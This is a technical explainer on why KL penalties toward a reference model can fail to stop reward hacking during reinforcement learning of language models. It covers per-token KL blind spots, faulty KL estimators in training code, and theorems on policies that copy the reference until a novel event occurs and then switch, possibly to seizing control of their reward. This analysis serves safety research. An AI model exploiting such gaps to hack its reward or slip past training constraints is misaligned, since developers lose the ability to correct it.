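# Why KL regularization toward a base model can fail to contain reward hacking

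## Reward hacking and the KL penalty

Developers who train a language model by reinforcement learning often add a penalty, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, for moving away from a frozen earlier copy of the model. They do this partly to stop the model from exploiting flaws in the score it trains on. The penalty can fail to prevent this because the frozen copy only supplies a probability for each next word given the preceding text, and that probability can be high in the middle of a text that the copy would almost never have started.

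A language model takes a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To generate text, a program draws a token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The text so far, including the prompt, is called the prefix. A base model is one trained only to predict the next token on a large body of text. Developers usually then fine-tune it on example answers, which is still next-token prediction but on more carefully chosen text.

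In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes a response, a scoring system gives the whole response a number, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The number may come from a reward model (a second network trained to predict which responses people prefer) or from a program that checks the answer. Either way, it is a proxy reward, because it only approximates what the designers want. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without doing what the designers want, or at the expense of it.

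Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) give a clear example in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Their policy read a passage from a book and wrote 24 more tokens. The reward was a score for how positive the text was, given by a classifier trained on Amazon reviews. Trained on that reward alone, the policy wrote "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" after each of the three passages in the paper's table. The classifier rated such output 99.97% positive on average. Adding an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for varied choices, produced slightly more varied gibberish with the same score.

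### The objective and its optimum

The usual remedy for reward hacking is to penalize the policy for departing from a frozen reference model. The reference model can be a base model, but the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as often being the fine-tuned model.

Write π(y | x) for the probability that the policy gives to response y after prompt x, and ρ(y | x) for the reference model's probability of the same response. The KL divergence of the policy from the reference is

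KL(π ‖ ρ) = Σ π(y | x) · log [ π(y | x) / ρ(y | x) ]

where the sum runs over all possible responses. In words: sample responses from the policy, take the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, and average. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one nat corresponds to a ratio of about 2.7. The divergence is zero only when the two models agree exactly. People call it a distance, though it isn't one in the strict sense, since swapping the two models changes the answer.

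Training then maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ ρ)

where r is the proxy reward, E is the average over prompts and the policy's own responses, and β sets the price of a nat. At β = 0 the reference drops out entirely. As β grows, the policy needs more reward to justify the same departure.

This objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Define a new distribution by taking the reference model's probabilities and multiplying each by exp(r/β):

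π*(y | x) = ρ(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. For any single prompt, the objective then equals β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The policy doesn't affect the first term, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when π equals π*. So the optimal policy is the reference model reweighted towards high-reward responses. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. They also point out that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring response or responses, even if the reward is perfect.

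The formula also shows how much extra reward a hack needs to offset its low probability under the reference. At the optimum, a reward advantage of Δ over an honest response multiplies the hack's odds relative to that response by exp(Δ/β), whether or not the advantage reflects anything the designers care about. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their reward model so that its scores on reference text had a variance of one, and for news summaries they set β to 0.1. One standard deviation of extra reward then offsets a response being 22,000 times less likely under the reference. For Reddit summaries they set β to 0.03, which raises the factor to roughly 300 trillion. These figures describe the optimum of the objective, not the trained models, because real training can stop well short of it. On the sentiment task, they measured a significant gap that mostly closed with longer training.

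The order of the two models in the KL divergence also matters. Because the average runs over the policy's own samples, the penalty is large where the policy writes things that are improbable under the reference, and small where it stops writing things that are likely under the reference. For example, suppose there are only two possible tokens. If the reference gives one of them a probability of 0.001 and the policy gives it 0.5, the divergence is about 2.8 nats. If the reference gives it 0.5 and the policy gives it 0.001, the divergence is about 0.7 nats.

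The KL penalty on a response grows without bound as the response's probability under the reference model approaches zero, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a response with zero probability is off limits. Ordinary language models never output an exact zero, however, so the penalty is always finite and rules out no response entirely.

Summing over all possible responses is infeasible, so training code estimates the divergence from text the policy has written. It runs both models over that text and, at each token, subtracts the reference's log-probability from the policy's. Sequence KL is the divergence between the two models' distributions over whole responses. Per-token KL is the divergence between their next-token distributions after a given prefix, and sequence KL is the expected sum of these per-token terms. The policy writes the prefix in every term, which leads to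 the problem described at the start.

### From melodies to reasoning models

The objective predates chatbots, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces it to work on optimal control from 2005 and 2007. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) brought it to neural networks that generate sequences, specifically melodies and molecules. They trained a network to predict the next note, froze a copy, and then trained a second network to follow rules of music theory while penalising its divergence from the copy. They added the penalty because hand-written rewards often "cannot be fully trusted". They didn't fully trust the data-trained network either, because they had observed that such networks tend to wander and repeat the same token excessively. The music-theory reward was meant to correct such faults.

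Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models and human preferences. They wanted the KL term to keep the policy's output varied and within the range where the reward model was accurate. On the style tasks, where people judged only the style of a continuation, they also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. In some runs they chose a target divergence instead of a fixed β, 10 nats for positive sentiment and 6 for vivid description, and a controller raised or lowered β by up to 2% per update until the policy settled at the target.

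Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, kept the KL penalty when training a policy to summarise Reddit posts, again to prevent collapse onto one kind of output and to keep the text close to what the reward model had seen. They also published summaries from an over-optimised policy, at a KL of 250. These still gave the rough gist of each post, but the wording was strange, and phrases like "negatively effecting" and "pls halp" recurred across summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, made the penalty part of the training method for general-purpose assistants. The method subtracts the penalty from the reward at every token, with the stated aim of limiting over-optimisation of the reward model.

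InstructGPT used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which needs an extra network to estimate how well a half-finished response is going. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which needs less compute. It samples a group of responses to the same question, 64 in that paper, and scores each against the group's average. GRPO also moves the KL term from the reward to the loss function and averages it over the tokens of the response. The paper set the KL coefficient to 0.04.

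*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which used GRPO to train a model that reasons at length before answering, gives a practical reason for the move. A penalty that accumulates over the response may discourage the long responses that the training was meant to allow. The paper also describes periodically replacing the reference with the latest policy, because the policy can move far from its starting point over thousands of training steps. After a few replacements, the penalty limits the policy's distance from a recent checkpoint but not its total distance from the original model.

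Current practice is split, but Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that, as of 2026, most implementations of training on human preferences still use a KL penalty against a reference model. Applied work also uses it. For example, *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which describes a model for catalytic materials, includes the penalty in its GRPO training to guard against degraded language, format drift and "exploitative outputs".

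By contrast, recipes for training reasoning models and agents largely omit the KL penalty. In *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, a lecture that accompanies the book, Lambert lists several examples: GLM-5, the Kimi models from K2 to K3, and TMax, a recipe for command-line agents. TMax, which Lambert helped write, is the only one listed with a measured trade-off. A small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the team set β to zero. These teams now try to control the gap between the model being trained and the slightly different copy that generated its samples, which is a source of instability in long agent runs.

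Lambert's explanation is that rewards from a checking program are much less prone to over-optimisation than rewards from a reward model. This is plausible for a maths problem with a known answer. It is less convincing when the program is, for example, an incomplete set of software tests, which is still a proxy that a policy can pass without doing the job.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2026) found that even without a KL penalty, reinforcement learning on a model's own samples tends towards solutions with a small KL divergence from the original model, among the many solutions to a new task. This helps to explain why models trained without a penalty keep most of their earlier abilities. It is less reassuring about reward hacking, because a hack can also be close to the original model.

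### The safety hope and an early doubt

Much of this history concerns keeping text readable and training stable, but a more ambitious reason for the penalty is to keep the policy from doing terrible things. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) explain the reasoning in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* before arguing against it. If the reference imitates people the designers trust, and those people would almost never do some terrible thing, then a policy close to the reference should almost never do it either. KL divergence looks well suited to this purpose because it rises sharply when the policy makes a rare action common, while other measures of difference can stay small.

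The minimum KL divergence a policy needs to produce a rare kind of response every time grows only with the logarithm of that rarity. Suppose the reference produces such a response once in a million tries. A policy that always produces it must diverge from the reference by at least 13.8 nats, the natural logarithm of a million. It reaches that minimum if it chooses among such responses with the same relative probabilities as the reference. For a one-in-a-billion response, the minimum is 20.7 nats. For comparison, Ziegler and colleagues allowed their sentiment policy a KL divergence of 10 nats over 24 tokens.

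Cohen and colleagues raise a different objection, that the reference model only predicts what trusted people would do. In unfamiliar situations, a good predictor has to assign some probability to actions those people would never take, and a policy optimized for reward can exploit that probability. Their argument concerns a purely predictive base model, which they describe as the reference for all leading language models. That description was already somewhat inaccurate in 2024, since InstructGPT used a fine-tuned model as its reference, and the recipes without a KL penalty have since made it outdated.

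A less formal version of the doubt appeared on the forum LessWrong, in a question titled *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*. The poster starts with a thought experiment about a device that makes any stated outcome happen. Its owner wants their mother out of a burning building, and the device gets her out by blowing the building up. The poster argues that game-playing systems of the 2010s often found solutions like this, while language models rarely do, and asks whether limits on how far training can shift a model's behaviour are part of the reason.

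According to one sceptical reply, the KL term "mostly operates on a sentence-sentence level", so it prevents gibberish but does little to restrain a model's long-term plans. The model can still hack its reward by writing good paragraphs that lead naturally to the hack.

The reply offers this as an intuition, without experimental evidence, but an accident reported by Ziegler and colleagues fits part of it. A bug reversed the sign of their reward while the KL penalty still pulled the policy towards natural language. Labellers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the reversed reward taught the policy to write nothing else, however innocent the opening passage. The researchers were struck that the output was not gibberish. The penalty had kept the language natural while the content became as bad as the reward could make it. The continuations were only a couple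 of dozen tokens long, so the episode supports the point about fluent text but doesn't test the one about long-term plans.

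## What a per-token KL penalty measures and what it misses

The chain rule relates sequence KL exactly to the per-token terms, so summing them loses nothing. The weakness comes from which prefixes the training code uses to compare the two models, and from what developers do with the per-token terms afterwards.

### The chain rule

A model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for each token given the prefix before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. For a response y of T tokens,

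log [ π(y | x) / ρ(y | x) ] = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_T

ℓ_t = log [ π(y_t | x, y_<t) / ρ(y_t | x, y_<t) ]

Here y_t is the token at position t, y_<t is everything written before it, and ℓ_t is the log-ratio of that one token. Now average both sides over responses sampled from the policy. The left side becomes the sequence KL. On the right, hold the prefix fixed and average ℓ_t over the policy's choice of next token. That gives the per-token KL at that prefix, so

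KL(π ‖ ρ) = E[ Σ_t KL( π(· | x, y_<t) ‖ ρ(· | x, y_<t) ) ]

where the dot stands for the whole next-token distribution and the policy writes every prefix. A single ℓ_t can be negative, but a per-token KL can't be, so a large term in one place never cancels against another.

If a policy always writes the same response, its total KL from the reference model depends only on how rare that response is under the reference. A one-in-a-million response gives a total KL of 13.8 nats whether it has five tokens or five thousand.

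A bad response with a low sequence KL is therefore one to which the reference model assigns a fairly high probability. This can happen even when the response is long and degenerate, because the reference conditions each token's probability on the tokens before it. Once a response contains odd tokens, more of them can become less surprising, so a thousand odd tokens can be less than a thousand times as surprising as one.

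### Entry cost and continuation cost

The following reference model is an invented illustration, with a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B. Its probability of writing B next is

(0.01 + number of Bs so far) / (1 + number of tokens so far)

The base model first gives B a 1% chance, then quickly adjusts to the share of Bs in the text. Suppose the policy writes B every time for 1,000 tokens.

| Position | Reference's probability of B | Cost in nats | Running total |
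|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 4.61 | 4.61 |
| 2 | 50.5% | 0.68 | 5.29 |
| 3 | 67% | 0.40 | 5.69 |
| 11 | 91% | 0.09 | 6.97 |
| 101 | 99.0% | 0.01 | 9.17 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.001 | 11.44 |

The first B adds 4.6 nats. This is the entry KL, the KL from starting a pattern that is unlikely under the reference. The continuation KL, which each further token of the pattern adds, is roughly inversely proportional to the number of tokens so far. The other 999 Bs together add 6.8 nats, and going on to 10,000 tokens would add only another 2.3.

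If the reference instead gives B an independent 1% chance at every position, the first B still contributes 4.6 nats, but so does every later one, and 1,000 Bs total about 4,605 nats. The adaptive reference would produce 1,000 Bs in a row about once in 93,000 attempts, and the independent one about once in 10²⁰⁰⁰.

At β = 0.1, the value Ziegler and colleagues used for news summaries, the KL penalty for the loop of Bs is 1.1 units of reward against the adaptive reference and 460 against the independent one. A flaw in the reward model could plausibly add enough reward to offset the smaller penalty.

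### Prefixes the reference would rarely write

By the hundredth token in the example, the prefix is 99 Bs. The per-token term there compares the two models' predictions for what follows 99 Bs, and both predict another B. The term doesn't depend on whether the 99 Bs should be there. Earlier terms already penalized them, mostly at the first token.

This happens in real models during on-policy distillation, which uses the same divergence without a reward. Developers train a small student model to match a larger teacher on text the student writes, so the teacher takes the place of the reference. In *Mismatch Matters*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3 models on mathematics problems. On a fixed set of prompts, the share of responses with repetitive loops rose from 16.8% before training to 48.4% after. In one response, the student wrote "You are a helpful assistant." over and over,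 and the median per-token KL in the loop fell to 0.0004 nats.

Yu and colleagues also took the repeating units from natural loops and built prefixes with different numbers of repetitions. Sixteen repetitions cut the KL between student and teacher by a factor of 63. When the teacher continued the student's looping text, it kept the loop going in 93% of cases. So the teacher provides almost no correction inside a loop. It is less clear why training produced more loops. They conjecture that the loops come from the interplay between the training objective and a teacher whose predictions depend on the student's text.

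The same problem appears in other distillation work. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) reports that the guidance signal vanishes entirely on repetition loops. In a case study in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student reached a valid answer but kept reasoning, looped on words such as "wait" and drifted into malformed non-English text. Many of those tokens still had a high probability under the teacher.

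Per-token KL can be misleading even when the prefix isn't gibberish. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) examines students trained only on problems they currently fail, so the prefix often contains a wrong step. The teacher then predicts what follows that step, which may reinforce the student's path. During this training, both KL and accuracy on held-out problems fell.

These experiments had no proxy reward, so they can't show a policy exploiting the weakness for gain. They do establish that a bad response can have a low per-token KL. In reinforcement learning, the reference is usually an earlier copy of the policy rather than a separate, larger model, so their predictions seem at least as likely to agree as those of the models in these experiments. According to the RLHF Book lecture, practitioners watch the KL curve during training because a very large value usually means a bug or a broken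 model. A small value is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

### Totals, averages and thresholds

Developers can summarise the per-token terms in several ways, and the choice determines which behaviour stands out. It helps to add a case of drift, meaning a change that builds up over a response through steps that are each small. Suppose a policy doubles the odds of B at every step. If the reference gives B a probability p, the policy gives it 2p/(1 + p), and the per-token KL is

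[ 2p / (1 + p) ] · log 2 − log(1 + p)

This reaches its maximum of about 0.06 nats when p is 0.39, where the reference gives B a constant 39% chance and the policy therefore writes B 56% of the time.

| 1,000-token response | Total KL | Average per token | Largest per-token KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Bs, independent 1% reference | 4,605 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| All Bs, adaptive reference | 11.4 | 0.011 | 4.6 |
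| Odds of B doubled, constant 39% reference | 60 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

A threshold of 0.1 nats per token never detects the drifting policy. A KL budget, a fixed upper limit on sequence KL for one episode, does detect it. If the budget is 20 nats, the policy reaches it after about 335 tokens. Against the adaptive reference, the policy could produce more than five million Bs before reaching the same limit.

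A threshold applied strictly to every token would catch the loop at its entry, since the first ten Bs each exceed 0.1 nats, but it would miss the other 990. It might also miss the entry if the policy could reach the loop through a series of smaller steps. Any rule that tolerates a few exceptions misses the loop entirely, because 99% of the tokens pass. Clipping has a similar effect because it shrinks the large terms at the entry. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* mentions earlier methods that clip per-token losses because very high terms make training unstable. With a clip at half a nat, the first B would count as 0.5 nats instead of 4.6.

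Averaging over length does the most to hide the KL penalty for entering the loop. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) defines its loss by sampling a position uniformly from the response, which amounts to such an average. In the example, the average is 0.011 nats for 1,000 Bs and 0.0014 for 10,000, so a longer loop gets a smaller penalty.

How much this dilution affects training depends on how developers apply the KL penalty. GRPO averages the KL term over the response's tokens, but it divides the reward term by the same length, so the penalty on the entry token keeps its size relative to the reward. The dilution then affects only the average KL that developers monitor. If they instead subtract the average KL from the reward for the whole response, the dilution also weakens the penalty.

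Real training concentrates its changes at a few token positions. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compares Qwen2.5-32B before and after reinforcement learning, on responses the trained models wrote to competition mathematics problems. In a model trained with the DAPO method and no KL penalty, over 83% of token positions showed near-zero divergence from the base model. With SimpleRL, a more conservative recipe, the figure was over 98%. Average divergence was highest near the start of responses.

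Those few positions had a large effect on performance. The team recovered the gains from training by inserting a small fraction of the trained model's token choices into text from the base model. Putting a similarly small number of the base model's choices into the trained model's text wiped out the gains. The experiment shows that a small average divergence can go with a large change in outcome, though it isn't evidence of hacking, because the gains were real improvements in mathematics. The team also measured Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure related to KL that never exceeds 0.69 nats, so their scale compresses any large KL at the token where a new behavior begins.

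### Which tokens the gradient penalises

Training adjusts the policy along a gradient, and here too there is a choice between treating the response as a whole and treating each token separately. Write g_n for the direction in parameter space that makes token n more likely after its prefix. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, set out the two versions, which in the notation used here are

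sequence gradient = E[ Σ_n ( ℓ_n + ℓ_{n+1} + … + ℓ_T ) · g_n ]

token-level gradient = E[ Σ_n ℓ_n · g_n ]

The gradient of the sequence KL weights each token by its own log-ratio plus all the later ones. Earlier log-ratios drop out because the token can't affect them. For any fixed prefix, g_n (the gradient of the token's log-probability) averages to zero over the policy's choices, so its product with the earlier log-ratios, which the prefix fixes, also averages to zero. Training moves against the sequence gradient to reduce the KL, which makes tokens with large weights less likely.

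The token-level gradient keeps only the token's own log-ratio and omits the token's effect on the prefix for everything after it. Suppose a token has a log-ratio near zero but leads to a passage where the policy and the reference differ by a nat at every step. The sequence gradient discourages that token, while the token-level gradient has almost no effect on it.

Tang and Munos (2025) derive the same split in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* and describe the token-level version as a partial gradient at best. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) proves a similar decomposition for a method that adjusts a model's output during generation, and the regulariser it proposes leaves out the part for later tokens.

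InstructGPT put the KL penalty in the reward, which gives the sequence-level version, while GRPO puts a per-token penalty in the loss. Zhang and Ba recommend the token-level version for reasoning models and agents, where responses are long and rewards are reliable. In their search-agent test, a sequence-level method scored 10.6% and GRPO scored 31.2%.

In the worked example, how much the sequence gradient helps against a policy that loops from the first token onward depends on the reference. For a policy that writes B almost every time, switching from the token-level gradient to the sequence gradient raises the weight on the first B from 4.6 to about 4,605 with the independent reference, but only to about 11.4 with the adaptive one. The later log-ratios are close to zero with the adaptive reference, so adding them up changes little. At the 0.0004 nats per token that Yu and colleagues measured,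 a thousand more tokens of looping would add only 0.4 nats.

The sequence gradient can even make the loop more likely, because training depends on a token's weight relative to the alternatives. Suppose ordinary prose from the same policy differs from the reference by 0.05 nats per token. A thousand tokens of prose then add 50 nats of KL and the loop adds about 11, so lowering the sequence KL makes the first B more likely. The token-level gradient would make it less likely, because it uses only the terms at that token, which are 4.6 nats for B and 0.05 for prose.

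### Three estimators and how they go wrong

All of this assumes that the training code computes what its developers intend, and often it doesn't. An exact per-token KL requires both models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, typically 130,000 to 260,000 of them, at every position. Most code uses only the probabilities of the token the policy actually wrote. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, discussed the formulas that practitioners now call k1, k2 and k3. With π and ρ standing for the two models' probabilities of the sampled token, they are

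k1 = log(π/ρ)

k2 = ½ · [ log(π/ρ) ]²

k3 = ρ/π − 1 + log(π/ρ)

k1 is the plain log-ratio, ℓ_t. It is right on average but noisy, and *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* notes that it can be negative even though KL never is. k2 is never negative and is less noisy when the models are close, but it has some bias. k3 adds to k1 a correction, ρ/π − 1, whose average over the policy's samples is zero, so k3 is also right on average and usually less noisy than k1. PyTorch's software documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that k3 is right on average only if the tokens came from the policy itself. On other tokens, the average is still some divergence, but not KL in either direction.

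k3 reduces noise, but it can underestimate the KL when the policy becomes nearly certain. For the 1,000 Bs against the adaptive reference, k1 adds up to 11.4 nats and k3 to 4.0. The 999 continuation tokens contribute 6.8 nats to the k1 total but 0.4 to the k3 total. The missing 7.4 nats belong to cases where the policy writes A, which almost never happen but give k3 an enormous value. A training run with a realistic number of samples would therefore tend to underestimate the loop's KL. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn more generally in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* that k3 can have severe bias or infinite variance when the tails of the two distributions differ.

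A more serious fault comes from how code turns the estimate into a gradient. Developers commonly put the estimate in either the reward or the loss. In the reward, the code treats it as a fixed number and makes the sampled tokens less likely in proportion to it. In the loss, software differentiates the formula directly. Changing the policy alters both the formula's value on each sample and the probability of drawing that sample, but differentiating the formula captures only the change in value.

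For k1, this removes the penalty. The reference's probability doesn't depend on the policy's parameters, so log ρ disappears when the software differentiates log π − log ρ. Only the gradient of log π remains, and its average over the policy's own samples is zero because the probabilities add up to one. The code reports a KL value that is correct on average, but the term adds only noise to training. Tang and Munos report seeing differentiated KL estimates in a number of open-source projects and papers, and name TRL and Open Instruct among the libraries that the problems they describe might affect.

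Liu and colleagues tested the k1 estimator as a loss term on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with β at 0.5, which would have been a heavy penalty if it had worked. The training curves were nearly indistinguishable from those of a run without a KL term. In Tang and Munos's small simulations, with 100 possible responses and no reward, gradient descent on this loss made the KL grow as noise moved the policy at random.

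Putting k3 in the loss, as in GRPO, does produce a penalty, but with the two models swapped. Tang and Munos show that for a single choice, the average gradient is that of KL(ρ ‖ π). They call this effect incidental because it comes entirely from the correction term that Schulman added to reduce noise. Multiplying that term by any constant keeps the estimate right on average but multiplies the penalty by the same constant, so a constant of zero removes the penalty.

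The swap matters for reward hacking because KL(ρ ‖ π) mainly penalizes a policy for abandoning what the reference does, and only weakly for adopting behavior the reference almost never shows. Liu and colleagues describe this in terms of the weight on a sampled token. The correct weight is log(π/ρ), which keeps growing as the token becomes rarer under the reference. Using k3 in the loss gives a weight of 1 − ρ/π, which levels off at 1. If the policy is nearly certain of a token that the reference gives a 1% chance, the correct weight is 4.6 and the k3 weight is 0.99. If the reference gives it a one-in-a-billion chance, the correct weight rises to 20.7 and the k3 weight is still about 1.

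The best policy under the swapped penalty is also different. For a single choice it is

π(y) = β · ρ(y) / ( λ − r(y) )

where λ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose a hack has one chance in a billion under the reference and scores one unit more than the only honest response, with β at 0.1. Under the intended penalty, the optimal policy hacks about 0.002% of the time. Under the swapped one it hacks about 90% of the time, and making the hack rarer still barely changes that. Training would have to stumble on such a hack before it could reinforce it, and GRPO applies its penalty token by token, so the calculation is only a guide. As Tang and Munos note, k3 token losses on text from the policy don't match even the partial gradient of any divergence between whole responses.

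Putting k3 in the reward has the opposite fault. The gradients from the loss and reward placements add up to the correct gradient, so k3 in the reward gives the correct gradient minus the gradient of the swapped penalty. This pushes one divergence down and the other up.

Two placements are sound when the training samples come from the current policy. Putting k1 in the reward gives the sequence gradient. Putting k2 in the loss gives the correct gradient for a single choice, even though its value is biased. When k2 is applied to each token separately, it gives the token-level gradient. Zhang and Ba also correct k1 and k3 for use in the loss by multiplying them by a factor that always equals one but whose gradient restores the missing part, though the corrected versions are still token-level.

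Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested four of these combinations in *A Comedy of Estimators*. They first used a toy model much like the worked example, in which the chance of writing a 1 depends on how many 1s came before, and confirmed that only putting k1 in the reward gave an unbiased gradient. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with β between 0.05 and 1.

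| Estimator and placement | Average effect on the policy | Training in Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in reward | Lowers the sequence KL | Stable |
| k1 in loss | None | Unstable in several runs |
| k3 in reward | Lowers the sequence KL but raises the swapped per-token KL | Partial or complete collapse |
| k3 in loss | Lowers the swapped per-token KL | Stable |

Of the two stable versions, k1 in the reward was more accurate than k3 in the loss. With Qwen and β at 0.05, its relative gain was 6.21% on mathematics tests and 19.06% on college physics, chemistry and biology. With Llama, the gains were 15.94% on mathematics and 3.65% on the science subjects. The two versions differ both in the direction of the KL and in whether each token is penalized for later divergence, so we can't tell which difference helped. Shah and colleagues looked for an explanation in the policies' entropy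 and the swapped KL but didn't find one.

Tang and Munos found a much smaller difference when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with β at 0.001. k3 in the loss and the correct gradient reached similar rewards at a given KL. They suggest that the policy stayed so close to the reference that the direction hardly mattered. The difference was larger when they distilled a 70-billion-parameter model into the 8-billion-parameter one, starting from a large divergence. k3 in the loss barely reduced the intended KL, while the correct token-level gradient reduced it steadily and the sequence gradient reduced it faster still.

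A policy that has found a hack far from the reference resembles the distillation case more than the lightly trained one, which suggests that the choice of estimator could matter for containment. None of these experiments tested that directly. The mathematics rewards came from checking final answers, and the researchers measured accuracy, training stability and KL but did not look for reward hacking.

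## Theorems on when a KL limit fails

Two papers from 2024 prove that a policy can get a very high proxy reward even when the training code computes sequence KL exactly and holds it under a fixed limit. Cohen and colleagues trace this to the reference model having to predict what trusted people would do in a new situation. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, trace it to rare but enormous errors in the reward.

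### The demonstrator and the imitator

Developers who want a policy to behave like trusted people (the demonstrator) can't compare it with them directly, because nobody can compute the probability that a person would write a given response. They can only compare it with a model that learned to predict what those people wrote (the imitator).

Cohen and colleagues show in Proposition 1 that a policy and a demonstrator can both be close to the imitator in KL divergence while the policy is infinitely far from the demonstrator. For example, suppose the demonstrator never deletes a user's files, the imitator deletes them 1% of the time, and the policy copies the imitator exactly. The KL divergence of the policy from the imitator is zero, and the KL divergence of the demonstrator from the imitator is 0.01 nats. But the KL divergence of the policy from the demonstrator is infinite, because the policy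 sometimes deletes files, which has zero probability under the demonstrator.

Training an imitator on the demonstrator's text only makes KL(demonstrator ‖ imitator) small. This divergence is an average over the demonstrator's text, so it hardly changes when the imitator gives a little probability to things the demonstrator never does. The policy can exploit that probability.

### Prediction with short programs

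Theorem 1 is about an imitator that predicts by Bayesian inference. It has many weighted hypotheses about how the text arises, and it predicts with the weighted average of their probabilities. After each symbol, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave the symbol, then rescales the weights to add up to one.

Suppose the imitator weighs two hypotheses about a text made of As and Bs. One has a weight of 99% and gives B an independent 1% chance at each position. The other has a weight of 1% and always predicts B with certainty. If a policy writes only Bs, the first B adds 3.9 nats of KL and the second adds 0.7. After those two Bs, the always-B hypothesis has 99% of the weight, so further Bs add almost nothing. The total never exceeds 4.6 nats, the logarithm of 100, because the imitator gives any run of Bs at least a 1% chance.

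Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, extends this to every hypothesis that a computer program can express. Each program reads the text so far and outputs probabilities for the next symbol. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler explanations start with more weight. Computers can only approximate the predictions, because there are infinitely many programs and some never finish running.

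The description length of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million Bs has a short description, while the results of a million coin flips usually need about a million bits. The description length of an event is the length of the shortest program that recognises it from the history.

### Theorem 1 and its proof

In this setting, an agent alternates between actions and observations. Trusted people chose the first actions, and the imitator ξ learned from them. A utility function U scores the whole history and serves as the proxy reward. An event is any condition on the history, and is unprecedented if it has never held before. One example in the paper is that the agent's next action will probably send an email to the White House.

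Suppose an unprecedented event E happens, and let h be the history up to that point. For any target v below the best achievable expected utility, there is a policy π whose expected utility exceeds v and for which

KL(π ‖ ξ) < log 2 · [ K(U) + K(E) + K( v · ξ(h) ) + d ]

ξ(h) is the probability the imitator assigned to the history, and d is a constant that accounts for a few lines of connecting code. The factor log 2 converts bits to nats. The paper divides by log 2 instead, which gives a valid but looser bound. The KL covers every action in the rest of the episode, under the least favourable observations. The expected utility is calculated from ξ's predictions of the agent's observations.

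The bound has no term for the length of the episode, the amount of training data or how safely the demonstrator behaved.

To prove it, Cohen and colleagues begin with a program that searches for a policy with expected utility above v. The program needs U, and its stopping condition needs v · ξ(h). For any hypothesis ν in the imitator, they then build a twin that predicts what ν predicts if E has not happened, and otherwise predicts the actions of the policy that the search finds. The extra code takes at most Δ bits, where Δ is the sum in the square brackets above, so the twin's starting weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of ν.

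Until E happens, ν and its twin make identical predictions, so every piece of training data multiplies their weights by the same factor. The ratio between the weights therefore stays the same however much data there is. This holds for every hypothesis, so when E happens the twins together have at least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. They all predict the near-optimal policy from then on. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the near-optimal policy gives it, so the log-ratio of the near-optimal policy's probability to the imitator's is at most Δ · log 2.

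Unless acting is urgent, the policy can copy the imitator until something new happens, and then switch. It uses none of its KL budget while it copies.

Cohen and colleagues assume, rather than prove, that the near-optimal policy is harmful, as it would be if an agent could secure the highest lasting reward only by seizing control of whatever sets the reward. Code that adds up rewards is very short, so K(U) is small even if the strategy that maximises them is elaborate. The theorem proves only that a near-optimal policy exists within the limit, and training might not find it.

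The bound may also be large by the standards of current practice. If Δ were 30 bits, the bound would be 20.8 nats, but 30 bits is less than four characters of ordinary text. If the extra code took 100 bytes, the bound would be 555 nats, far above the 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed their sentiment policy. Over a million tokens, however, 555 nats averages less than 0.001 nats per token. The theorem therefore matters most for long-running agents and for developers who set KL limits per token.

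### How slowly simple novelties run out

More training data leaves fewer simple events that have never happened, so K(E) should rise. But by Proposition 2, the description length of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity, including the logarithm of the logarithm of time.

The proof uses events of the form "the history has just reached length T". Each such event is unprecedented when it happens, and describing it takes about as many bits as describing T. However long the history already is, some larger T has a short description, such as ten to the power of a round number.

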